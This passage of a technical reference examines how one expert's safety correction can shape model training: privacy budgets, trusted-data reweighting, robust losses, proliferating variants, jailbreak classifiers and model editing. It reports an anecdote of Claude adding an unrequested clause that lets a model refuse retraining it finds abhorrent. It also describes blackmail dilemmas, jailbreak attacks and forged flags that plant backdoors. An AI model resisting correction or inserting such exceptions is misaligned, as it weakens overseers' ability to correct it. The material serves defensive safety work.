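With a noise multiplier of 1, the correction's push in the running example was 0.09 times the size of the random drift. Either method could make the push 20 times as large, or about 1.7 times the drift. Scale would raise the threshold to 20 in the same three steps, which works only if the gradient is that large. Sample would use the comparison in about 60 of the 1,200 steps instead of three.

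Sample looks better suited to a rare correction. The model has less time to forget between exposures, and Souly and colleagues conjectured that the number of separate gradient steps matters. Sample also keeps the noise in each step as large as the expert's clipped gradient. With Scale, the noise would be only a twentieth as large as the expert's gradient and would hide very little. Either method would barely change other people's protection, because the expert's comparison is one record in 100,000.

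Boenisch and colleagues gave different budgets to whole groups of records: 34% had a budget of 1, 43% a budget of 2 and 23% a budget of 3. Compared with a budget of 1 for every record, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 52.8% to 57.9% with Sample and 58.0% with Scale. When they fine-tuned BERT with budgets between 5 and 10, the gain was less than one point. They assigned the budgets at random, so the results do not show how much a model learns from one rare record with a large budget.

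An older approach gives every record the same budget and removes a record from training once it has used up that budget. Boenisch and colleagues note that the records left at the end are those the model already fits well. A correction with a large gradient would probably be among the first removed.

In *Your Privacy Depends on Others*, Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in methods like Sample. When some people choose stricter budgets, training must use other people's records more often to keep the batch size constant. Everyone still gets the promised ε and δ, but those two numbers describe only one point on a curve of possible privacy losses, and protection elsewhere on the curve can get worse. An attacker could choose other people's budgets to make it easier to detect whether a targeted person's record was in the data. The attacks succeeded against 62% of targets. Kaiser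 and colleagues propose that the guarantee also include an explicit limit on this extra risk.

A waiver also covers only the expert's own privacy. If the flagged prompt came from a user's conversation, the developer would need to get that user's consent too or rewrite the prompt.

### Using a small set of trusted examples

A developer can also use trusted examples to decide how to treat the rest of the data. An early version is the gold loss correction, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*. It has three steps:

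1. Train a model on the untrusted labels.
2. Run it on the trusted examples and average its predictions for each correct label. This estimates how often people record label j when the right label is i.
3. Train a new model. For untrusted examples, adjust its predictions by these error rates before comparing them with the recorded labels. For trusted examples, make no adjustment.

The method works very well when label errors are consistent. In one set of tests, 5% of the data was trusted, and each other label had some chance of being switched to one particular wrong class. The table shows test error, averaged over label error rates from 0 to 100%.

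| Dataset | Trusted data only | All data, no correction | Gold loss correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 39.6% | 53.3% | 6.6% |
| Film-review sentences | 45.4% | 50.2% | 24.9% |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 35.9% | 56.2% | 15.8% |

When the errors on CIFAR-10 were spread evenly over all classes, trusted data gave almost no advantage. The error rate was 9.0% with trusted data and 9.1% with a correction that used none.

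The estimate assumes that the chance of an error depends on the correct label and not on the individual case. Safety labels can easily violate this assumption, because raters may recognize most reasons to refuse and still miss one unfamiliar danger. A single error rate for all refusals would hide that. The method also gives the expert's comparison no extra weight, and the running example has no wrong labels from the same family for it to correct.

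#### Scoring examples by their gradients

The method of Ren and colleagues sets a new weight for each example at every step. It calculates how a small increase in that example's weight would change the loss on the trusted set after one gradient step. Up to a constant, the result is:

weight of example i = max(0, gᵢ · g_trusted)

The dot product is positive when the example's gradient points in a similar direction to the trusted set's average gradient. Examples that would increase the loss on the trusted set get a weight of zero. The program then rescales the weights in the batch so they add up to 1. This method makes training take about three times as long.

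The effect on a rare correction depends on what the trusted set contains. Suppose the set has 200 comparisons about common requests, and the correction's gradient is at right angles to their average gradient. The method then removes the correction by giving it a weight of zero. Now suppose one of the 200 comes from the dangerous family and has a gradient of size 20 in the same direction as the correction's. The correction would get at least 2.6% of the weight in its batch, instead of the usual 0.4%, according to a calculation made for this reference.

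The expert's own comparison could serve as the trusted one, since Ren and colleagues allow the trusted set to be part of the training data. But the model might then learn only that comparison's exact wording, so trusted examples worded differently would be more useful.

According to *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025), Shu and colleagues (2019) instead used the trusted set to learn a general function that maps an example's loss to its weight. If the loss is the function's only input, a true correction and a wrong label with the same loss get the same weight, which brings back the original problem.

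In federated learning, *FLTrust* (2020) had the server collect a small clean dataset as a basis for trusting participants. The resulting models were as good as those from plain averaging without an attack, even when many participants were malicious. Erbani and colleagues classify several defences that use clean server data as methods for participants with similar data. They also describe BOBA, a later method for participants whose data differ. It uses server data to estimate each participant's mix of labels and discards participants whose estimates look abnormal. An expert who reports a danger missing from the server's data could also look abnormal.

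### Letting the expert choose between models

If half the participants send 0 and half send 10, no robust rule can determine which half is honest. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) studied list-decodable learning, which handles such cases by returning a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be nearly right. Here the list would be 0 and 10, and one trusted example could show which is correct.

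In the general case, a fraction α of the data is genuine, and the rest can be anything. False data can't change the answer much if it resembles the genuine data. If it differs a lot, it forms a separate cluster and produces its own candidate answer. The list of candidates can often be limited to about 1/α, or a power of that number. The number of trusted examples needed to choose among m candidates is proportional to log(m), so choosing among 400 takes only twice as many as choosing among 20.

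Suppose again that 1 rater in 20 recognizes a danger. A vote or a standard reward model would follow the other 19. A list-decodable learner could return about 20 candidates, including one that reflects the minority's judgment, and the expert could identify that one with a few test cases, without needing a majority. Halpern and colleagues propose training several reward models and having the developer pick one at random. Having an expert choose among the models for safety questions would improve on this proposal.

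The method needs a minority large enough to form a cluster. Charikar and colleagues' error bound for estimating an average grows in proportion to 1/√α, where α is the minority's share of the data. This factor is 4.5 when α is 5%. For one correction among 100,000 comparisons, it is 316, and the list of candidate estimates could have 100,000 entries or more. Their general results also assume convex losses, which neural networks don't have.

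*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) explains that earlier algorithms could produce only low-accuracy lists of candidate estimates. We can use trusted examples to pick the best candidate from such a list, but it may still be inaccurate. The paper studies when more accurate lists are possible for the basic problem of estimating an average.

### Weighting the loss

Importance weighting multiplies the loss of chosen examples by a fixed number. In the running example without per-example clipping, a weight of 4 would raise the correction's contribution to the batch average from 0.08 to 0.32, slightly more than the other 249 comparisons combined. In the convex model with a weight penalty of 0.0001, the developer needed at least 34 comparisons like the expert's, so a single comparison would need a weight of at least 34.

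Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that the effect of such weights can disappear in large networks (*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*). They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, networks trained with very different class weights behaved similarly.

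Weighting examples, like using the worst-group loss, has little effect when a large network can fit every training example. Theorists had already proved that for linear classifiers on data that a line can separate, long training leads to the same boundary whatever the weights. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters restored part of the weights' effect, but dropout, another common form of regularization, did not. Removing examples of one class from the data had a lasting effect on predictions, and weighting the loss did not undo it.

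This is less of a problem for a short fine-tuning run. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, the more extreme weights affected predictions for more than 100 passes through the data, and developers usually stop after three or four. A weight on the expert's comparison should therefore still matter after three passes. However, Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes rather than single examples, and weighting one comparison heavily may teach the model only that comparison.

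#### Why weights help early

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) examined the early phase more closely. A small network was trained on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without re-weighting the loss, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With re-weighting, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

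They explain this with a two-layer linear model. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the model learns to tell the common classes apart about √R times sooner than the rare ones. Weighting each example by 1 over the square root of its class's frequency removes the delay. If one class is 1,000 times rarer than another, each of its examples gets about 32 times as much weight, far less than the 1,000 times needed to give both classes equal total weight. The weighted and unweighted models are the same at the end of training.

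*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) ran a small experiment similar to the cat-and-dog one and also found that the effect of weighting fades and that a parameter penalty restores some of it. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) describes an alternative, the vector scaling loss, which can succeed where ordinary weights fail in networks that fit every training example.

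### Losses that focus on the worst cases

Importance weighting requires the developer to choose which examples matter. Other methods automatically give more weight to examples the model handles badly. One is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), the worst-group objective that Sagawa and colleagues combined with strong regularization. It requires group labels, but they chose this approach over guarding against every possible shift in the data, which can mean training the model for implausible cases.

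If nobody has labeled the groups, the loss itself can serve as a guide. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, introduced a loss with one adjustable setting, the tilt t:

tilted loss = (1/t) × log(average of e^(t × loss))

Each example's gradient then gets a weight proportional to e^(t × loss). Under a logarithmic loss, this equals 1/p^t, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. Compare an example at 1% with one at 95%:

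- With t = 1, the first gets 95 times the weight of the second.
- With t = −1, it gets 1/95 of the weight.

The tilt therefore affects rare corrections and wrong labels in the same way, strengthening both when it is positive and weakening both when it is negative. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025) shows the trade-off on data that arrive one example at a time. With a positive tilt, the model classified nearly all the rare points correctly but misclassified more of the ordinary ones. With a tilt of −0.2, it missed about half of the rare points.

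#### Dropping the most extreme examples first

Another common objective, conditional value at risk (CVaR), trains only on the examples with the highest losses. If it used the top 10% of a batch of 250, it would train on 25 examples. If the expert's comparison were one of them, its weight in the average loss would rise from 0.4% to 4%. But if 5% of the labels in the batch were wrong and those examples had the highest losses, they would make up about half of the 25.

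*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) showed that such errors harm CVaR. On a dataset for predicting whether defendants would reoffend, CVaR was less accurate than ordinary training and fluctuated more. It performed well and stably after the researchers removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples, chosen for their high losses. When they then reversed 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training got slightly worse and CVaR got much worse.

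DORO sorts each batch by loss, drops the small share of examples with the highest losses as likely errors, and applies the worst-case objective to the rest. The table shows accuracy on the worst-off group.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| Hair colour in photographs | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| Toxic comments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

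The researchers used group labels to choose the best settings and version of each model, so a developer without such labels should expect smaller gains. They found no satisfactory way to choose without these labels.

DORO could still remove the correction it is supposed to help. In one experiment on photographs, the best setting dropped the 0.5% of each batch with the highest loss, which is one example in a batch of 250. If the expert's comparison is the example dropped in all three steps where it appears, the model learns nothing from it. A developer who has verified the comparison can prevent this by exempting it from the trimming.

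In 2025, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas pointed out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* that DORO's algorithm has no guarantee on its error or running time. They give a method with both guarantees for linear models with convex losses. Its error grows with the square root of the share of corrupted data. CVaR amplifies outliers, so their method is instead designed for test cases whose features have shifted somewhat from the training data, which amounts to adding a penalty on large parameters. This penalty gives no extra weight to a rare family of requests and could make a single correction harder to learn.

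## Turning one correction into many examples or a separate safeguard

The expert's comparison contains only one prompt and two answers, however much weight it gets in training, and one prompt isn't enough to determine which of its details made the request dangerous. A developer can supply that information through proliferation, which means generating many similar training examples from one observed case. The developer can also leave the main model's training unchanged and build the correction into a separate safeguard, such as a second model that blocks dangerous requests.

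### How proliferation works

1. **Describe the problem.** The expert writes down what makes the flagged request dangerous, so that other people can tell which requests belong to the same family.
2. **Generate variants.** A language model writes new requests that keep the dangerous feature but change the wording, length, language or stated purpose. The preferred answer to each is a refusal.
3. **Generate harmless near-neighbours.** These requests look similar but lack the dangerous feature, so the preferred answer is a helpful one.
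4. **Check the examples.** The expert reads a sample of both sets.
5. **Train.** The developer mixes both sets into the ordinary data.
6. **Test.** The developer tries the trained model on requests that played no part in the earlier steps.

Without examples of similar requests that it should answer, the model could learn to refuse everything on the topic. Similarly, some of the backdoors that Pallakonda and colleagues planted also affected requests without the trigger.

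If the expert reads 100 randomly chosen variants and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 3%. A sample can still miss an unwanted idea that runs through the whole set. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, Lundqvist (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to prepare documents for training a model to accept human correction, even in extreme cases. Claude's instructions for generating the documents included an unrequested exception that allowed a model to decline to carry out changes it found abhorrent. However many of these documents the model was trained on, it never consented to objectionable retraining, although the method worked for other unintuitive beliefs. This is one user's anecdote, but it suggests that the expert should read the generator's instructions as well as its output.

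Revising the answers before training can also greatly reduce misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues had a model draft answers to ethical questions, then rewrite each one to follow Anthropic's written principles more closely. A model trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved in about 1% of test cases, compared with 19% without the rewriting step.

### Rapid Response

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested proliferation as a defence against jailbreaks. They gave the defence one successful example of each of six attack strategies. A language model with 70 billion parameters summarized the strategy behind each example, then made 1,000 attempts to write similar attacks with other harmful goals. The researchers used these attacks and harmless requests from real users to fine-tune an input classifier, a model that decides whether to block each request. They did not retrain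 the three language models that the classifier protected.

New attacks that used the same strategies succeeded 99.6% less often, and attacks that used variants the classifier had not seen succeeded 93.6% less often. The classifier blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. Peng and colleagues attribute this partly to training the classifier on the same collection of harmless requests that they used for testing.

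They also trained the classifier on a dataset of the same size that only repeated the observed examples. Attacks then succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over familiar strategies and unseen variants, compared with about 1.3% when the dataset included generated attacks. So copying the expert's comparison 1,000 times would probably achieve much less than writing 1,000 variants of it. The number of generated attacks mattered more than the quality of the generator. Switching from the weakest generator (8 billion parameters) to the strongest (405 billion) reduced attack success by about 40%, and some intermediate upgrades didn't help.

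The expert's correction may be harder to teach. These attacks disguised requests that safety-trained models normally refuse, so the classifier mostly had to learn to recognize the disguises. The expert has found a danger that the model misses even when nobody disguises it, so training on the variants has to teach the danger itself. Peng and colleagues also assumed that someone detects a successful attack soon afterwards. They warn that rapid response may not be enough when a single answer can do serious damage.

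### How variants fare under influence limits

Suppose the developer adds 1,000 variants to the 100,000 comparisons in the running example. The variants then make up about 1% of the data, and 92% of batches contain at least one. The table, calculated for this reference, compares the variants with the expert's single comparison.

| Influence limit | One comparison | 1,000 variants |
|---|---|---|
| Per-example clipping at 1 | Total contribution of 0.012 over the run | Up to 12 |
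| Private training with σ = 1 | Push is 0.09 times the random drift | Up to 86 times |
| Weight penalty of 0.0001 in a convex model | At least 34 comparisons needed for 90% refusals | More than the minimum |
| Reinforcement learning with groups of eight answers | 21% chance of sampling a refusal in three uses | About 77 groups with a refusal in one pass |
| Majority of three ordinary raters | 0.7% chance of the right label | About 7 variants with the right label |
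| Median of the gradients in a batch of 250 | Almost no influence | Almost no influence |
| Cap on each contributor's total influence | Counts as one contributor | Still counts as one contributor |

The figures for clipping and private training assume that all the variants push the model in the same direction. If only a tenth of each push went in the shared direction, the figures would fall to 1.2 and 8.6, still far higher than for a single comparison. The variants also appear in about 1,100 separate steps instead of three, which would help if Souly and colleagues are right that a model needs a certain number of separate steps.

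Some limits remain just as strict when one correction is turned into many variants. A batch contains two or three variants on average, far too few to move a median. If the developer sends the variants back to ordinary raters, nearly all of the variants will get the wrong label, so the developer should keep the expert's label on each variant.

A cap on each contributor's total influence also applies to all 1,000 variants together, so they can't increase the expert's influence, but they may improve the direction of the update. When the program adds up their gradients, the parts that depend on particular wordings partly cancel, so more of the sum reflects what the variants have in common.

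Proliferation can also weaken a user's privacy protection. If the flagged request came from a user's conversation, every variant may contain details from it. With a budget of 2 for each record, group privacy allows a total of 2,000 for that conversation, which is no protection. Treating the conversation and its variants as a single record restores the budget of 2, but also the 7.4% ceiling on the refusal rate. The expert can reduce the exposure by describing the danger without the user's details and generating variants from that description. Even then, the formal guarantee would not hide that someone had made such a request.

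Generating variants also multiplies mistakes. If the expert is wrong, 1,000 variants can teach the model to refuse a whole family of harmless requests. An attacker who gets one forged flag past review would get 1,000 training examples, four times the number of documents that created a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. The developer should verify a flag before generating anything from it.

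### Safeguards outside the main model

A separate classifier doesn't have to be trained on the other 100,000 comparisons. If its training set consists of 1,000 variants of the correction and 1,000 near-neighbours, the variants make up half of the data instead of 1%. The developer can also remove the classifier quickly if the flag turns out to be wrong. But the main model can still give the dangerous answer, so the classifier offers no protection once someone has a copy of the model and can run it without the classifier.

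#### Classifiers trained from written rules

Rapid Response starts from an observed attack, while *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a written list of restricted and permitted topics. The researchers used language models to generate requests and answers for each topic, then to translate, paraphrase and disguise them to cover more cases. A developer could add the expert's correction to such a system by adding a restricted topic, listing the harmless topics closest to it and retraining the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues found the list of permitted topics essential for limiting needless refusals.

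In automated tests, the protected model refused more than 95% of new jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers increased the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. People spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an earlier, stricter version. Nobody got it to answer all ten target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, though some harmful information got through. One apparent success came from a programming error that kept sending text to the user after the classifier had flagged it, so developers need to test the whole system as well as the classifier's decisions.

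Later testing found weaknesses in this design, which used one classifier for requests and another for answers. A classifier can recognize some exchanges as harmful only when it sees the request and answer together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer in the context of the request. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

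| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attack queries | Weaknesses per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |

The evidence for an improvement is weaker than it appears from these rates, because the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally strong, the second would have had two or fewer of the 15 weaknesses about a quarter of the time, according to a calculation made for this reference.

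The savings in compute and the gains in accuracy on harmless requests are clearer. The final system first uses a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activations, which takes almost no extra compute. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier. The system then combines that classifier's score with a probe's. This used less than a fortieth of the compute of the single classifier and flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with an earlier rate of 0.38%. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that got the system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts outside the paid testing programme had found such methods for the two-stage system without probes, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

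When a danger is rare, even a classifier with a low false-alarm rate can block many more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose the family in the running example accounts for 4.7 requests per million, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly blocks 1 in 10,000 harmless requests. Per million requests, it stops about four dangerous answers and refuses 100 harmless requests. The classifier is worth using only if a dangerous answer does more than about 24 times as much harm as a needless refusal.

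#### Whether a narrow danger is easier to block

Even a single forbidden behaviour can be hard to block completely. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried to stop models from giving detailed help with building a bomb, and every defence they tested failed against at least one attack. They fine-tuned three versions of an older OpenAI model on 3,725 attacks mixed with ordinary data. Versions trained on a larger share of attacks resisted jailbreaks better but refused more harmless requests. All three handled attacks similar to their training data well, but they gave dangerous help in response to one unfamiliar kind of request 10–60% of the time.

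Wang and colleagues' own classifier stopped all but one of 321 known attacks, and the remaining attack worked consistently. These results are for models from 2024, and the later classifiers are much stronger, but the results still show why a developer should test variants that differ widely from the generated ones.

#### Written rules and blocked releases

A developer can also turn the correction into a written rule, such as a text pattern that blocks matching requests. People can read the rule, and it takes effect without training. Peng and colleagues had a language model write and refine such patterns. After one example of each attack strategy, the patterns reduced the success of similar attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on unseen variants than the fine-tuned classifier did. Written patterns are therefore a good temporary measure while the developer trains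 a classifier. A pattern that quotes a user's request can expose private details.

Even if no training method has fixed the problem, the developer can still prevent harm by withholding the new model until it reliably refuses the dangerous family of requests. One flag can justify this decision, because the company doesn't have to average it with other judgments. But every user then has to wait for the new model, including those who would never make such a request.

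The company also needs a clear condition for ending the block. If the model refuses 29 out of 29 randomly chosen requests from the family, the company can be 95% confident that the refusal rate is above 90%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is above 99% requires 299 refusals in a row. These calculations assume that the test requests represent what users will ask.

### Editing the model

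Model editing changes a few parameters directly to alter a specific output. In one common approach, the developer picks a parameter matrix W inside the network. For the flagged request, this matrix receives an input vector k and produces the output Wk. The developer finds an output v that would lead to a refusal, then changes the matrix:

new W = W + (v − Wk) × uᵀ, with u chosen so that u · k = 1

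The new matrix maps k exactly to v. For any other input x, the output shifts by (v − Wk) × (u · x). If a paraphrase of the flagged request has u · x = 0.4, it gets only 40% of the change, and the model may still give dangerous help. The model may also refuse a harmless request with u · x = 0.7, which gets 70% of the change.

Editing bypasses batch averages and gradient clipping, so the expert's correction can have its full effect on the flagged request. But the formula contains no information about which other requests belong to the family, so editing is better suited to a single fact, such as who holds an office, than to a danger that people can ask about in many ways. Later training can also undo an edit, because it changes both W and the earlier layers that produce k. Testing only the exact prompt, or only the first few words of the answer, would overstate how well an edit works for users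 who rephrase requests and read long answers.

Developers can make knowledge easier to remove by planning for its removal during pretraining. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Anthropic studied a way to confine knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses to separate modules, which can then be switched off. This would help with a danger the developer anticipated, but a danger that an expert discovers later may depend on knowledge spread through the rest of the model.

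### How far a correction generalizes

Even many varied examples can teach a model too narrowly. Kutasov and colleagues studied this with fictional dilemmas in which Claude Sonnet 4 could pursue a goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. They compared several kinds of training data:

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No added data | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
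| Similar dilemmas, with answers that discuss ethics more | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% or less |

Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar situations had only a small effect. Answers that explained the model's reasons worked much better. Training the model to advise users facing dilemmas matched the best result with 1/28 as much text, even though the model didn't face the dilemmas itself. This advice data also produced the best overall score on a separate, broader audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did little to improve that score.

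The researchers also trained models on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about AI systems behaving well. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In May 2026, Anthropic also published *Model Spec Midtraining*, which found that teaching a model its written specification before alignment training helps that training generalize.

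The expert's explanation of the danger could therefore be useful training material by itself, as the results of Hu and colleagues also suggested. But Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as a weakness to one jailbreak. A family of dangerous requests is narrower than a general tendency to misbehave, so a developer could reasonably combine direct examples with explanations. These experiments used millions of tokens, so they don't show how much one explanation would achieve.

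*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence. AI agents developed training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations designed to reveal misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours. However, the agents could measure their progress on public benchmarks, and a danger that an expert has just discovered has no benchmark yet.

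Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic, is less optimistic. *Interpretability team priorities update* reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings can be true, since Chen and colleagues selected the best methods for well-understood problems. A developer with a single flagged case has much less to work with, and should assume that the model has learned the correction narrowly until tests show otherwise.

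### Testing whether the model learned the correction

To test a correction, the developer trains the model with and without it and keeps everything else the same. The version with the correction includes the variants and near-neighbours. A third version trained on only the original comparison would show how much proliferation added. The developer then runs five tests:

| Test | Desired result with the correction | Likely problem if the test fails |
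|---|---|---|
| The exact flagged request | At least 90% refusals | The correction had too little influence |
| Paraphrases of that request | About as many refusals | The model learned the wording |
| Other requests from the dangerous family | At least 90% refusals | The model learned one request but not the danger |
| Harmless near-neighbours | No more refusals than without the correction | The model refuses too broadly |
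| All four tests again after more training | Similar results | Later training weakened the correction |

Someone who has not seen the generated variants should write the test requests. If the same language model writes both the training and test sets, they may share phrasing that real users don't use. The developer should also keep the test requests out of training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like those in a test can make misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much elsewhere.

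Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds, since Pallakonda and colleagues found that the seed alone can determine whether a model learns a behaviour. The developer should look at each run's refusal rate as well as the average.

The test of harmless requests needs the largest sample. If the correction raises needless refusals from 1% to 2%, the developer needs about 1,200 harmless near-neighbour requests per version for the difference to equal two standard errors. With 100 requests per version, the expected counts would be one and two refusals, too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

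The later training used in the persistence test should resemble the training the developer plans to do. In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, the improvements survived reinforcement learning, but that training also targeted harmless behaviour, which may have reinforced the improvements. In its summary of the work by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether those improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A developer who plans to train the model further on mathematics or programming should repeat the tests after that stage, and again after compressing the model for release.
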